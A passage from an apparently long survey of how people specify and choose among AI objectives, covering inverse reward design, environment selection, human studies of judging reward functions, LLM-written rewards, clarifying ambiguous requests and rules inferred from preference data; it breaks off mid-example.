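The same formula can describe much more than reward design. The framework of Jeon and colleagues, introduced earlier, is called *reward-rational choice*. It gives the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c from a set C as

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. In Inverse Reward Design, C contains all the functions Alice could have written, and ψ gives the behaviour each one produces in training. Active Inverse Reward Design keeps ψ but replaces C with a short list.

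Switching a robot off is also a choice in this sense. The person could have left it running, so the options are the robot's planned movement and the same movement cut short. The robot can infer that the person thought stopping was better than continuing. An instruction is likewise a choice among the instructions the person could have given. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but it can infer that the person probably didn't want that, because they could have told it to stand still.

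A system can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, if the pieces are independent given the true reward. It can also choose which kind to request by expected information gain. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons later. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards most, because each one shows that an action beats many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them down more than demonstrations did, because comparisons also rank the poor options.

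These results match the finding that large sets work best for the first question and small sets for later ones. A sensible procedure would first have Alice write a reward function or book a flight herself, and then have her choose between poor options.

Jeon and colleagues warn that a system can draw the wrong conclusions if it makes wrong assumptions about which options the person considered. This is a problem for Inverse Reward Design because nobody thinks through every possible reward function before writing one. A short list avoids most of this problem because the system has a record of the options it showed, though it still has to assume that the person considered all of them.

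### Changing the situation as well as the options

Active Inverse Reward Design asks all its questions about one training environment, so the answers can't reveal preferences about anything missing from that environment. Comparisons between calendars in which nobody travels have the same limitation. If every flight in the training environment is during the day, no answer can reveal what Alice thinks of overnight flights.

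Larian and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose a second environment contains differences between courses of action that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce. Then some wrong reward function agrees with the true one on every comparison in the first environment but fails in the second. In the flight case, adding a large enough overnight penalty to the true reward produces such a function. Every daytime comparison comes out the same, but the function gives the wrong answer once overnight flights appear.

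The remedy is to have the system choose the environments too. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the system proposes a new environment and the designer writes a reward function that works there. The method draws on *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which a designer writes a separate proxy reward for each training environment and the system treats each one as independent evidence about the true reward.

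In one example, a car has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, among two other cars and two traffic cones. The system keeps 500 candidates for the true reward function, considers 64 randomly chosen road situations, and proposes the situation with the highest expected information gain. With simulated designers, this reduced regret faster than proposing random situations or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful situations looked easy, such as an almost empty road where the current reward function made the car crash.

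*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) instead keeps the choice between reward functions and repeats it across a batch of environments. The chooser sees the same list for each environment and picks the function that works best there. The agent plans cautiously in the meantime, for example by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the expected reward.

In a simulated 12 by 12 grid world, Active Inverse Reward Design approached the best possible behaviour after about 50 answers but never fully recovered the true reward. The batch version recovered it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. For instance, one list was enough when the questions about it covered ten environments. When each batch introduced new features, the batch version needed about 40 answers.

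This comparison used a way of choosing questions that needed less computation than the best one in the original work, because Liampas lacked the computing power for the others. He also tried collecting one answer for a whole batch, which would save the chooser a lot of effort. This failed because a function could be the best in one environment and the worst in another, and the system never settled on a single reward. The cautious agent also sometimes stayed near its starting point because it was uncertain about the reward for going anywhere else, a problem he calls "blindness to success".

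Larian and colleagues approach the problem from the side of a teacher who already knows the true reward. Their algorithm first selects environments that together reveal as many differences between reward functions as possible, then selects feedback within them. They generated 50 layouts for each of two kinds of grid world and kept ten of each for testing. On the test layouts, the algorithm's regret was zero in one kind of grid world and close to zero in the other. The same amount of feedback spread at random left higher regret. The teacher gives demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, and never makes mistakes, but does not choose between reward functions.

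### Related studies with people

He and Dragan also tested their method with 14 robotics experts from their own university. The experts spent ten minutes getting to know the features, then wrote reward functions for the merging car over four rounds. He and Dragan counted how often the resulting cars collided, left the road or broke one of five other rules. The cars broke the fewest rules when the system had chosen situations for their information gain. In some of the situations that experts rated as the most problematic, the car broke no rule but did something like narrowly miss another car. People who saw what a reward function did could therefore notice faults that the automatic checks missed.

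In a newer study by Merker and colleagues, 12 participants compared simulated movements of a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Earlier demonstrations had taught the system poorly about one feature, such as the distance to a laptop. The study varied whether the system discarded what it had wrongly learned about that feature before choosing its questions, and whether it told participants which feature to focus on. Both changes significantly improved the reward function that the system recovered after ten answers, and they worked better together. Participants also found the questions easier when they knew what to look at.

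But focusing on one feature has drawbacks. Some participants wanted to weigh it against the others. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, when only one feature was in doubt, these focused questions helped at first but later made performance worse, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the rest. The participants had also been told what the robot was supposed to do, so the study did not test whether they could work out their own preferences.

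The experts wrote reward functions and Merker and colleagues' participants compared movements, so neither group had to choose between reward functions. Liampas expects it would be very difficult to judge a function by its weights alone. He suggests showing the chooser the route each function produces and highlighting the steps where the routes differ most.

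## Can people judge a reward function by inspecting it?

Liampas was worried about lists of weights, but a machine can also propose a reward function as a decision tree or a few lines of code. These are easier to read but not necessarily easier to judge. Two of the main studies with people use a small computer game called Hungry Thirsty.

In the game, an agent moves around a 4 by 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it cannot eat until it drinks.

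### One reward function in three forms

Here is a reward function for the game as a weighted sum of features, where each feature is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it is false:

reward per step = 1 × (not hungry) + 0.2 × (hungry but not thirsty) − 0.05 × (hungry and thirsty)

A decision tree gives the same numbers through a series of questions:

- Is the agent hungry? If not, the reward is 1.
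- If it is hungry, is it also thirsty? If not, the reward is 0.2. If so, it is −0.05.

And here it is as code:

```
def reward(hungry, thirsty):
    if not hungry:
        return 1.0      # the goal
    if not thirsty:
        return 0.2      # ready to eat
    return -0.05        # needs water first
```

Most readers would probably approve of this function. Reaching the goal earns the most, and being ready to eat earns more than being thirsty.

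Reward functions are traditionally written as weighted sums. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined how researchers had designed rewards for self-driving cars. The researchers behind eight papers described their process, and all of them had written a weighted sum and then adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

A tree can express things that a simple weighted sum cannot, such as a penalty that applies only below a certain altitude. Bewley and Lécué proposed a way to learn such trees from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, and *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refined it for simulated aircraft. The method first gives each flight a total score, choosing the scores that best fit the comparisons. The tree's questions sort the moments of all the flights into groups, called leaves. The reward for a leaf is the average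 score of the flights that pass through it, weighted by how long each one spends there. The method grows the tree by adding whichever question most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong, then prunes questions that contribute little.

The resulting trees had about 20 leaves. On three flying tasks, agents that used them typically lost 4% to 12% of the advantage that an agent with the true reward has over one that acts at random. Agents that used rewards learned by neural networks, which are much harder to read, lost at most about 1%.

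Bewley and colleagues then inspected one of the trees, which had 17 leaves and rewarded an aircraft for chasing another. It correctly gave a low reward for flying below an altitude of 50. But it did not capture the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, because its smallest distance threshold was 43.3. Some of its splits also used features that play no part in the true reward. A careful reader might well have rejected this tree, yet the agent that used it did slightly better than one that used the true reward. Bewley and colleagues could spot these flaws because they had written the true reward themselves and used it to simulate all the comparisons. A person choosing between trees would not have the true reward to check them against.

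### Who selects among rewards written by language models?

Language models can write reward functions as code, and for some tasks developers use plain-language principles instead. Eureka, which Nvidia researchers released in 2023, was an influential early system for writing reward functions as code. It gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and asked for a batch of reward functions. It then trained an agent on each function, scored the agents, and returned the best function to GPT-4 to improve, with a summary of its training. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Eureka's rewards reached the level of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

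Eureka selected reward functions by a score, and a person's main contribution was to define that score in advance. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) removed even that contribution. Its system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the task. A language model uses the description to write both reward functions and programs that measure success. Three of these programs then vote on which reward function produced the best agent.

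Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and opening a cabinet. On every task, each system's final reward functions did worse on average than the simulator's default. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten runs beat the default on at least three tasks, but Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best run using measures they had written themselves. The voting could also fail if the language model misunderstands the task, because its reward functions and its measures of success could share the same mistake.

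*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang et al., 2025) applied Eureka's approach to a robot hand that rotates objects by touch. Five language models wrote a total of 2,000 reward functions, and the system selected those whose agents completed the most rotations. The most successful one used 7 variables and 24 lines of code, compared with 66 variables and 111 lines for a reward function designed by people. It also led to more rotations per attempt in simulation (5.48 against 4.92).

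Field and colleagues present the shorter code as more interpretable, but they did not test whether anyone could interpret it. Short code gives a person less to check, but the person may still reach the wrong verdict. The behaviour was hard to predict even with a simulator. In simulation, the agents trained on the machine-written rewards kept control of the object for less time than the agent trained on the human-designed reward, but on the real hand, the three that Field and colleagues tried kept control for longer on average.

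Some systems involve people. For example, Cardenoso and Caarls describe how Text2Reward revises its reward code in response to human feedback. But showing people the behavior each candidate reward function produces requires training, which takes a lot of computation. In Text2Touch, even the short training run used to screen a candidate took 150 million simulated steps. If people could judge a reward function by reading it, they could discard bad candidates before any training.

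### Why readable terms are not enough

An agent receives reward at each step, and training pushes it to maximise the total. So to judge a reward function, a reader has to work out which course of action gives the highest total.

Suppose a version of Hungry Thirsty gives the agent 1 point for each step when it is not hungry, 0.7 points for each step when it is hungry but not thirsty, and nothing otherwise. These weights look sensible because eating earns more than being ready to eat. Now suppose a round trip between the water and the food takes 20 steps, and the agent is not hungry for 8 of them, hungry but not thirsty for 6, and thirsty for the other 6. It earns 8 × 1 + 6 × 0.7 = 12.2 points. If it instead stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns 20 × 0.7 = 14 points, so the best strategy is never to eat.

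| Points when hungry but not thirsty | Steps in a round trip | Total for fetching food | Total for staying at the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 12.2 | 14.0 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 10.1 | 9.8 |

Lowering the weight to 0.5 fixes the problem. Moving the food closer, so that the agent spends 3 steps instead of 6 on each leg of the trip, also fixes it. Nobody can tell from the formula alone whether 0.7 is too high, because that depends on the map.

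The function shown earlier in three forms has a weight of only 0.2, and it fails for a different reason. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, trained agents on it using three standard learning algorithms with various settings. On average, the agents were free of hunger for 1.6 of their 200 steps. In one layout of the grid, the best possible agent is free of hunger for about 96 steps and would earn at least 90 points under this function, whereas an agent that stays at the water can earn at most 40. The function therefore favours the right behaviour in that layout, but the agents failed to learn it. They probably discovered the small reward for drinking quickly and rarely got as far as the larger one. Someone inspecting the function could foresee this only by predicting how training would go as well as what the best strategy is.

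Uncertain outcomes make the arithmetic even harder. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car that earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Although the crash penalty is five times the reward for a safe trip, a car that crashes on one trip in ten still earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so driving beats staying parked. Driving is better whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. For the car to stay parked at a 10% risk, the penalty would have to exceed 90 points.

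### How experts do

Reinforcement learning experts make these mistakes too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experts to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. In 53% of cases, the optimal behaviour under the reward function was far from what the expert intended.

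The experts typically treated each number as a rating of how good a situation is. By that standard, a reward of 0.7 for being ready to eat is fine, because it is lower than the reward for having eaten. But a learning algorithm adds up the rewards. Booth and colleagues think their results support treating a written reward function only as evidence, as Inverse Reward Design does.

Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had *overfitted* their reward functions. An overfitted function beats some alternative under the algorithm and settings its designer used, but loses to it across a wider range of algorithms and settings. In separate computer experiments, they ranked thousands of reward functions by how well agents trained with them performed. When they changed a setting such as the learning rate, the new ranking was largely unrelated to the old one. Which of two reward functions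 is better may therefore depend on how the agent is trained.

Those experts wrote reward functions, but Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between them. The researchers told participants that they were working with an expert on Hungry Thirsty and gave them the expert's ranking of 12 recorded games, with videos. Participants then saw pairs of reward functions, mostly based on ones written by people in Booth and colleagues' study, and picked the one they thought better matched the expert's preferences. A pick counted as correct if agents trained on that function performed better than agents trained on the other.

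Some of the pairs of reward functions looked very similar. In one pair, the functions differed only in the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, which was 0 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Agents trained on the first were free of hunger for 31.6 steps on average, compared with 1.2 steps for agents trained on the second.

Given only the functions, the ranking and the videos, participants chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Three of the 11 got every pair right, but more than half did no better than chance. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". A two-way choice with 65% accuracy provides about 0.07 bits of information, roughly an eighth of what a yes/no answer with 90% accuracy provides.

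The study was small, with only four pairs per person in each condition. Muslimani and colleagues also deliberately included functions that differed in scale or that ranked situations by their immediate reward, so people might do better on ordinary pairs. But the participants were specialists, the game is tiny, and each function consisted of four numbers. People seem unlikely to do better with 24 lines of code for a robot hand.

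### What a score adds

In the other two conditions, participants also saw a score for each function called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. It compares the expert's ranking of recorded behaviours with the ranking that the reward function would give them. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The driving example has four options: driving safely, staying parked, driving with a 10% chance of a crash, and crashing. They form six pairs. A person who would rather stay parked than risk a crash disagrees with the reward function on one pair and agrees on five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

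Participants chose correctly 93% of the time with the score, and 95% with the score and a chart showing where the two rankings differed. They also rated the task as less demanding, and most said the additional information helped them understand the reward functions.

However, a person or a computer can pick the higher of two scores without understanding either reward function. The score gave participants information about the right answer that they would otherwise have had to work out from the rankings and videos. That information was unusually good, because Muslimani and colleagues generated the "expert" ranking from the game's true measure of success. The improvement is therefore better evidence for ranking behaviours than for inspecting rewards. A real expert would also have to spend time ranking the games, and the study's timings don't include that time.

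A follow-up study used preferences from a real person. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the weights for the eight features of the reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent must land a spacecraft between two flags. The participants saw descriptions and pseudocode for every feature, along with 15 pairs of video clips and the expert's preference for each pair. After each change to the weights, they saw the total reward their function gave each clip. Six also saw the alignment score.

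Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the target 63% of the time when participants had the score and 20% of the time when they didn't. The standard error for the five people without the score was 20 percentage points, which implies that one person's agent succeeded almost every time and the other four people's agents almost never did. Participants with the score still changed the weights 44 times on average, so the task was not quick even with readable features and immediate feedback.

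These participants worked with weights and formulas, and none had to judge code written by a language model. Muslimani, Du and colleagues say most reward design tools, including those based on language models, need too much training time for an interactive study.

### Which explanations help people understand a reward?

Sanneman and Shah, in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), tested many ways of explaining a reward function on people. Participants understood the reward less well and found the task more demanding as the number of features grew. Stating the reward directly was effective for both simple and complex functions, but giving all or nearly all of the information increased the workload. Of the other methods, *abstractions*, which simplify the reward, helped understanding most. They also reduced the workload when there were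 many features.

Direct information worked well here, but Muslimani and colleagues' participants did poorly with it, possibly because the studies measured different things. In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) analysed four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches an agent's and found two underlying components: whether the person and the agent have similar features and weights in mind, and whether they would behave similarly given the reward. Reading the weights should help with the first component, but choosing between reward functions also requires the second. Sanneman adds that an abstraction has to suit the task and the user, so a summary that works for one robot may not work for another.

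Another approach is to show people the totals instead of the weights. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested this with 124 non-experts, using an agent that played a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected in the future, some saw heat maps of what the agent attended to, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither.

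In Hungry Thirsty, such bars could show that an agent expects nearly all its reward from drinking, which nobody can see by reading the reward function. But the predictions come from a trained agent, so people would still have to train one on each candidate function.

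## How do language models put competing readings of a request to a user?

Almost everyone who uses an AI system types requests, but few people will ever inspect a reward function. When a request is unclear, a language model can reply with sentences that spell out what it might mean. A user can understand "no meetings before noon London time" without doing arithmetic about rewards, and the assistant doesn't have to train anything to produce it. But the model has to notice that a request has several readings, find the right ones, and decide whether to list them, ask about them or guess.

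### Listing the readings

Saparina and Lapata's method shows the user all the readings at once. In one example, a user asks when Bohemia ruled Silesia, a region in central Europe, and then asks, "What other state ruled it?" The reply lists three readings, each with its own answer: the state before Bohemia (Greater Moravia), the state after it (the early Polish state) and the ruler in the 14th century (the Holy Roman Empire). The user can take the answer they need without another exchange.

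Few datasets record how people understood a question, but some record several valid answers to it. Saparina and Lapata therefore trained their model on answers alone. It reasons about the request, lists its readings and answers, and earns a reward that depends on the kind of question:

- If the question is ambiguous, the reward is the share of the valid answers that appear in the list.
- If the question has only one meaning, the reward is the share of the listed answers that are valid.

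Only unambiguous questions teach the model to keep its lists of answers short. If a question has one valid answer and the model adds a wrong one, its reward drops from 1 to 1/2. If a question has three valid answers and the model lists two of them along with two wrong ones, its reward is 2/3, and leaving out the wrong ones would not raise it.

The table shows how often models listed every valid answer to an ambiguous question. The small model has 4 billion parameters and the large one has 235 billion.

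| Questions | Small model, instructions only | Large model, instructions only | Small model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about a passage | 45.5% | 50.4% | 61.0% |
| Database queries | 3.8% | 18.3% | 74.1% |
| Database queries from an unfamiliar dataset | 9.3% | 38.2% | 49.1% |

A user needs only the reading they meant, so these figures understate how often the list would help. If the user is equally likely to mean any of the valid readings, the candidate ceiling equals the average share of valid readings that the model found. For the trained model, this share was 78% for conversations, 82% for database queries and 67% for the unfamiliar dataset.

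The penalty for spurious readings worked for database queries, where a computer can check an answer by running it. On queries with one meaning, the valid share of the listed answers rose from 19% to 75%. In conversations, where the reward depended on how many words two answers shared, that share stayed at 41%. People who ask a clear question would therefore often get a list anyway. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, offering too many readings is better than silently committing to the wrong one. For everyday requests, having to read the extra interpretations could become a nuisance.

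In a human evaluation, three annotators judged whether the reading fitted the answer in each of 172 pairs, and about 90% did. The fit matters because a user who picks the right reading but gets an answer to a different one is no better off. But the annotators had no intended reading of their own to look for, so the evaluation did not test whether people can choose. Some of the model's mistakes would make choosing impossible, such as readings that only rephrased the question or just noted that it was ambiguous.

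### When the right reading is missing

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) measured the candidate ceiling more directly, using a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. The robot learns from demonstrations paired with short commands, which can be vague. For example, someone might guide the arm along a curved path and say "Stay away" without saying from what. The method gives a language model the command, the demonstrated path and the shortest possible path, and asks it for every clarified command that would explain the difference between the two paths.

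The test covered six simulated preferences, namely staying close to or away from each of the three objects. Some commands left out the object ("Stay close") and others left out what to do about it ("Table"). Hwang and colleagues counted a set of candidates as correct if any candidate in it matched the true preference. This happened in 76.4% of cases, and the model returned 1.12 candidates on average.

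If the model always returned at least one candidate, at least 88% of its sets contained exactly one. A person shown one of those sets could only have accepted or rejected the model's guess. In this test, "Stay away" could refer to only three objects, and "Table" could go with only two instructions. Listing every possibility would have raised the ceiling to 100% and given the person at most three short sentences to compare. The demonstration helped the model narrow the options, but in nearly a quarter of cases the model ruled out the right one.

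No person chose among the candidates in this study, and the robot trained on all of them, including the wrong ones. The clarified commands still helped the language model mark which parts of the scene mattered. With clarified commands, 71% of its marks were right, compared with 53% with vague commands and 79% with clear ones.

### Asking a question instead

The ambiguous questions in Saparina and Lapata's two main datasets have 2.2 or 2.3 valid answers on average, so picking the right one gives about 1.2 bits of information at most. The answer to one well-chosen clarifying question can give nearly as much. For the request about horror films and thrillers, the assistant could ask whether the budget applies to both genres.

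Saparina and Lapata compared their model with one that learned to ask clarifying questions. Their model's answers were closer in meaning to the correct ones, scoring 83.0 against 75.1. However, the two systems used different underlying models, and another language model answered the questions in place of a user.

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined how models balance asking and assuming in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*. They gave a simulated user a short list of preferences that together settle what a request means. In a request about senior employees, for example, one preference might settle whether "senior" refers to age, rank or length of service. The model being tested can either answer or ask a question. If it answers wrongly, the simulated user points out which preferences it violated. If it asks about something on the list, the user states the relevant preference. If it asks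 about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgment.

Without instructions about ambiguity, the models usually answered straight away. This was true of two commercial models released earlier in 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and of two open models. Dutta and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions. The table shows averages per conversation for ambiguous factual questions. A clean conversation has no wrong assumptions, repeated questions or irrelevant questions.

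| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Length in turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 32% |
| Ask about any ambiguity | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 25% |
| Detailed advice on when to ask | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 39% |

Telling the model to ask questions cut its wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but it then kept asking the same questions. The share of conversations without a mistake fell from 36% to 17% on database queries and rose from 20% to 30% on requests for charts. Dutta and colleagues derived the detailed advice from the mistakes in 600 earlier conversations. This advice produced the highest share of mistake-free conversations on all three kinds of request, though most conversations still contained at least one mistake.

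Developers write their own instructions for each product, so a model's default behaviour is weak evidence of how a product built on it handles ambiguity. Some coding agents, for instance, ask the user multiple-choice questions before they start work, which is a small-scale version of choosing between interpretations.

Dutta and colleagues' simulated user has settled preferences, never misunderstands a question and never gets tired of answering. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, also trained a coding agent with simulated users, but then tested it on people. They rewarded the agent for completing tasks and adapting to user preferences, and deducted points for questions that would take the user effort. The deduction was 0.1 points for a question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that would require the user to read code or documentation.

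In the study, 33 people with programming experience used three agents to fix software problems over 300 sessions. Each session began with a short message that left out details. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other two agents. Participants thought it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions, and more often complained that the others asked too few. They gave it an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before this training and 3.79 for GPT-5.

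The trained agent solved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% before training and 85% for GPT-5, so its higher rating probably came from the conversation rather than the result. Despite the deductions during training, it asked people more high-effort questions than the other agents did, and some participants complained that its questions were generic or that it repeated itself when they didn't have the details it asked for. Sun and colleagues suggest that the simulated users were a poor guide to how much effort a question takes. Real users may find such questions even harder, because they can't look up the full description of the problem and the correct fix, as the participants could.

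### Rules inferred from past choices

Training may be one reason models tend to answer rather than ask clarifying questions. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven collections of human preferences between pairs of answers. In HH-RLHF, a widely used collection, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 7 percentage points. A model trained on these choices could learn a general rule against asking questions, even though nobody wrote down or agreed to such a rule.

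Movva and colleagues' method makes such rules explicit. First, a small neural network called a *sparse autoencoder* learns 32 features that describe how the two answers in a pair differ, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on the pairs where that feature is strongest. Finally, a statistical model estimates how much each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length. On average, these readable features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing.

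The first step needs no grades and shows what a collection of pairs could reveal. Pairs in which both answers express traditional values, or both express secular ones, can't reveal a preference between the two.

Developers can then accept or reject the rules. On LMArena, a site where the public votes on pairs of answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, and the winning answers often contained unsafe material. Movva and colleagues rejected the rule against refusing by reversing the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data picked the safe answer 46% of the time on a standard test, up from 9% before the change and compared with 25% for guessing. The model's other scores did not change significantly.

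Some inferred rules need more interpretation. In another collection, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The raters might have disliked environmental advice, but 75% of them placed themselves at the centre or left of politics, and the examples suggested that they were objecting to material unrelated to the users' requests. "Penalise sustainability" and "penalise irrelevant material" both fit these votes, but only the first would penalise a relevant answer to someone asking for an eco-friendly holiday. A developer shown both rules could easily choose between them, whereas a reward model could learn either one.

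A language model can also propose the rules itself. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-step procedure for deriving from preferences a *constitution*, a short list of principles that a language model can use to judge answers.

1. A language model looks at each pair and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
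2. The system groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records which answer it favours, if any.
5. The system discards principles that don't help to predict the choices or that rarely apply, and ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones.

To check that the principles carried information, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the preferences in one dataset, so that the worse answer was always marked as preferred. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of these reversed choices. With a constitution inferred from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed choices outside those pairs. The constitution made little difference on the original preferences, because GPT-4o's choices already matched them without it.

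Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that a principle can predict people's choices without being their reason for making them. Some of the constitutions favoured wordy answers, for example, though the raters probably didn't set out to reward wordiness. The problem is worst for individual users. One experiment inferred three principles for a user from only nine choices, and many other sets of three would presumably have fitted those choices too. The experiments judged principles only by how well they predicted the choices, so an obvious next step would be to ask the user to pick among them. Movva and colleagues did ask three outside researchers about 47 of their features. The researchers found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful, which is encouraging but doesn't show that anyone could tell a right description from a wrong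 one.

### Choosing between values

In a larger experiment, people chose between the rules themselves. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to difficult messages, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

People often answer such questions with slogans, so GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they pay attention to when they make similar choices. It then wrote a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of those things, which the participant could edit. The cards separate values that share a name, such as "honesty", which can mean matching claims to the evidence, choosing words that nobody will misread, or speaking in line with one's feelings. A chatbot that follows the first meaning might add caveats that would be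 out of place under the third. Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a card.

Participants then compared pairs of cards. They read a story, written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to the other, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second for that kind of situation. The cards and arrows form a *moral graph*. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, which also counts indirect support. If some people judge card A wiser than card B, and others judge card D wiser than A, then D benefits from both judgments even if nobody compared D with B.

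The participants' judgments were consistent enough that the graph contained only one small loop. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest.

People can clearly do this task, and they accept the outcome, but it is harder to say whether they chose well. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect how persuasive the stories were. The stories were also about people, so someone who agrees that a character became wiser may still dislike the answers a chatbot gives when it follows the character's new value.

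### Criteria that change during grading

All these schemes assume that people know what they want before they see what a rule produces, but *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of software developers, casts doubt on that. It describes EvalGen, a tool for developers who need to check large numbers of answers from a language model. GPT-4 reads the developer's instructions to the model and proposes criteria, such as a limit on length. The developer keeps, edits or deletes these and can add others. For each criterion, a language model then writes several candidate checks, either short programs or instructions for another model. Meanwhile, the developer marks some answers as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those marks.

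EvalGen therefore combines both kinds of feedback. The developer reads the criteria and chooses among them, and also grades answers, and the grades determine which checks are used. In a test on product descriptions, the researchers picked the criteria and graded 16 answers. EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while nine checks from a fully automatic system caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On a second task, EvalGen's three checks did as well as the automatic system's five.

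Nine professionals then used EvalGen on a model that extracts the names of well-known people and organisations from tweets. Choosing from machine-written candidates seemed to work at this stage. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the proposed criteria reflected what they wanted, and one said the suggestions helped with "writer's block".

But the participants changed their criteria once they began grading, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. For example, two participants required the extracted names to be proper nouns. At first they rejected any answer that broke this rule, but after seeing more answers they decided it was enough for most of the names to comply. One of them also mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier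 grades. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. The two who had graded some answers before choosing criteria found it very useful, and one participant who had not done so thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

The study was small and its sessions lasted at most 75 minutes, so the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the answers they saw, and a new model would produce different ones. They compare the participants to teachers who revise their marking scheme as they discover which mistakes students make. It is also unclear whether the new criteria were better. Someone who relaxes a rule from "all" to "most" may have realised what they need, or may just have got used to what the model can do.

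Either way, a person's first choice of rule should be easy to revise. Our calendar user might sincerely pick the urgency reading, then discover after a month of interruptions that they and their colleagues disagree about what is urgent.

Another problem besides drift was that the same words could mean different things to different people. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore anything written as a hashtag, so "#Nike" in a tweet would produce nothing. Another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character and so suited only the second. A single tweet containing "#Nike", shown with the two possible outputs side by side, would have revealed the difference.

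## Do people choose better by reading the candidates or by seeing what they do?

Programs are the best test case for whether concrete examples, like the tweet containing "#Nike", generally help people choose better than descriptions do. Each candidate program is exact, a computer can run it on any input, and researchers can check whether the person ended up with the right one.

### A wrong query that looks right

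Here are two candidate queries for the earlier request to find the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog. They are written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and assume a single table with one row per pet.

```
-- Query A
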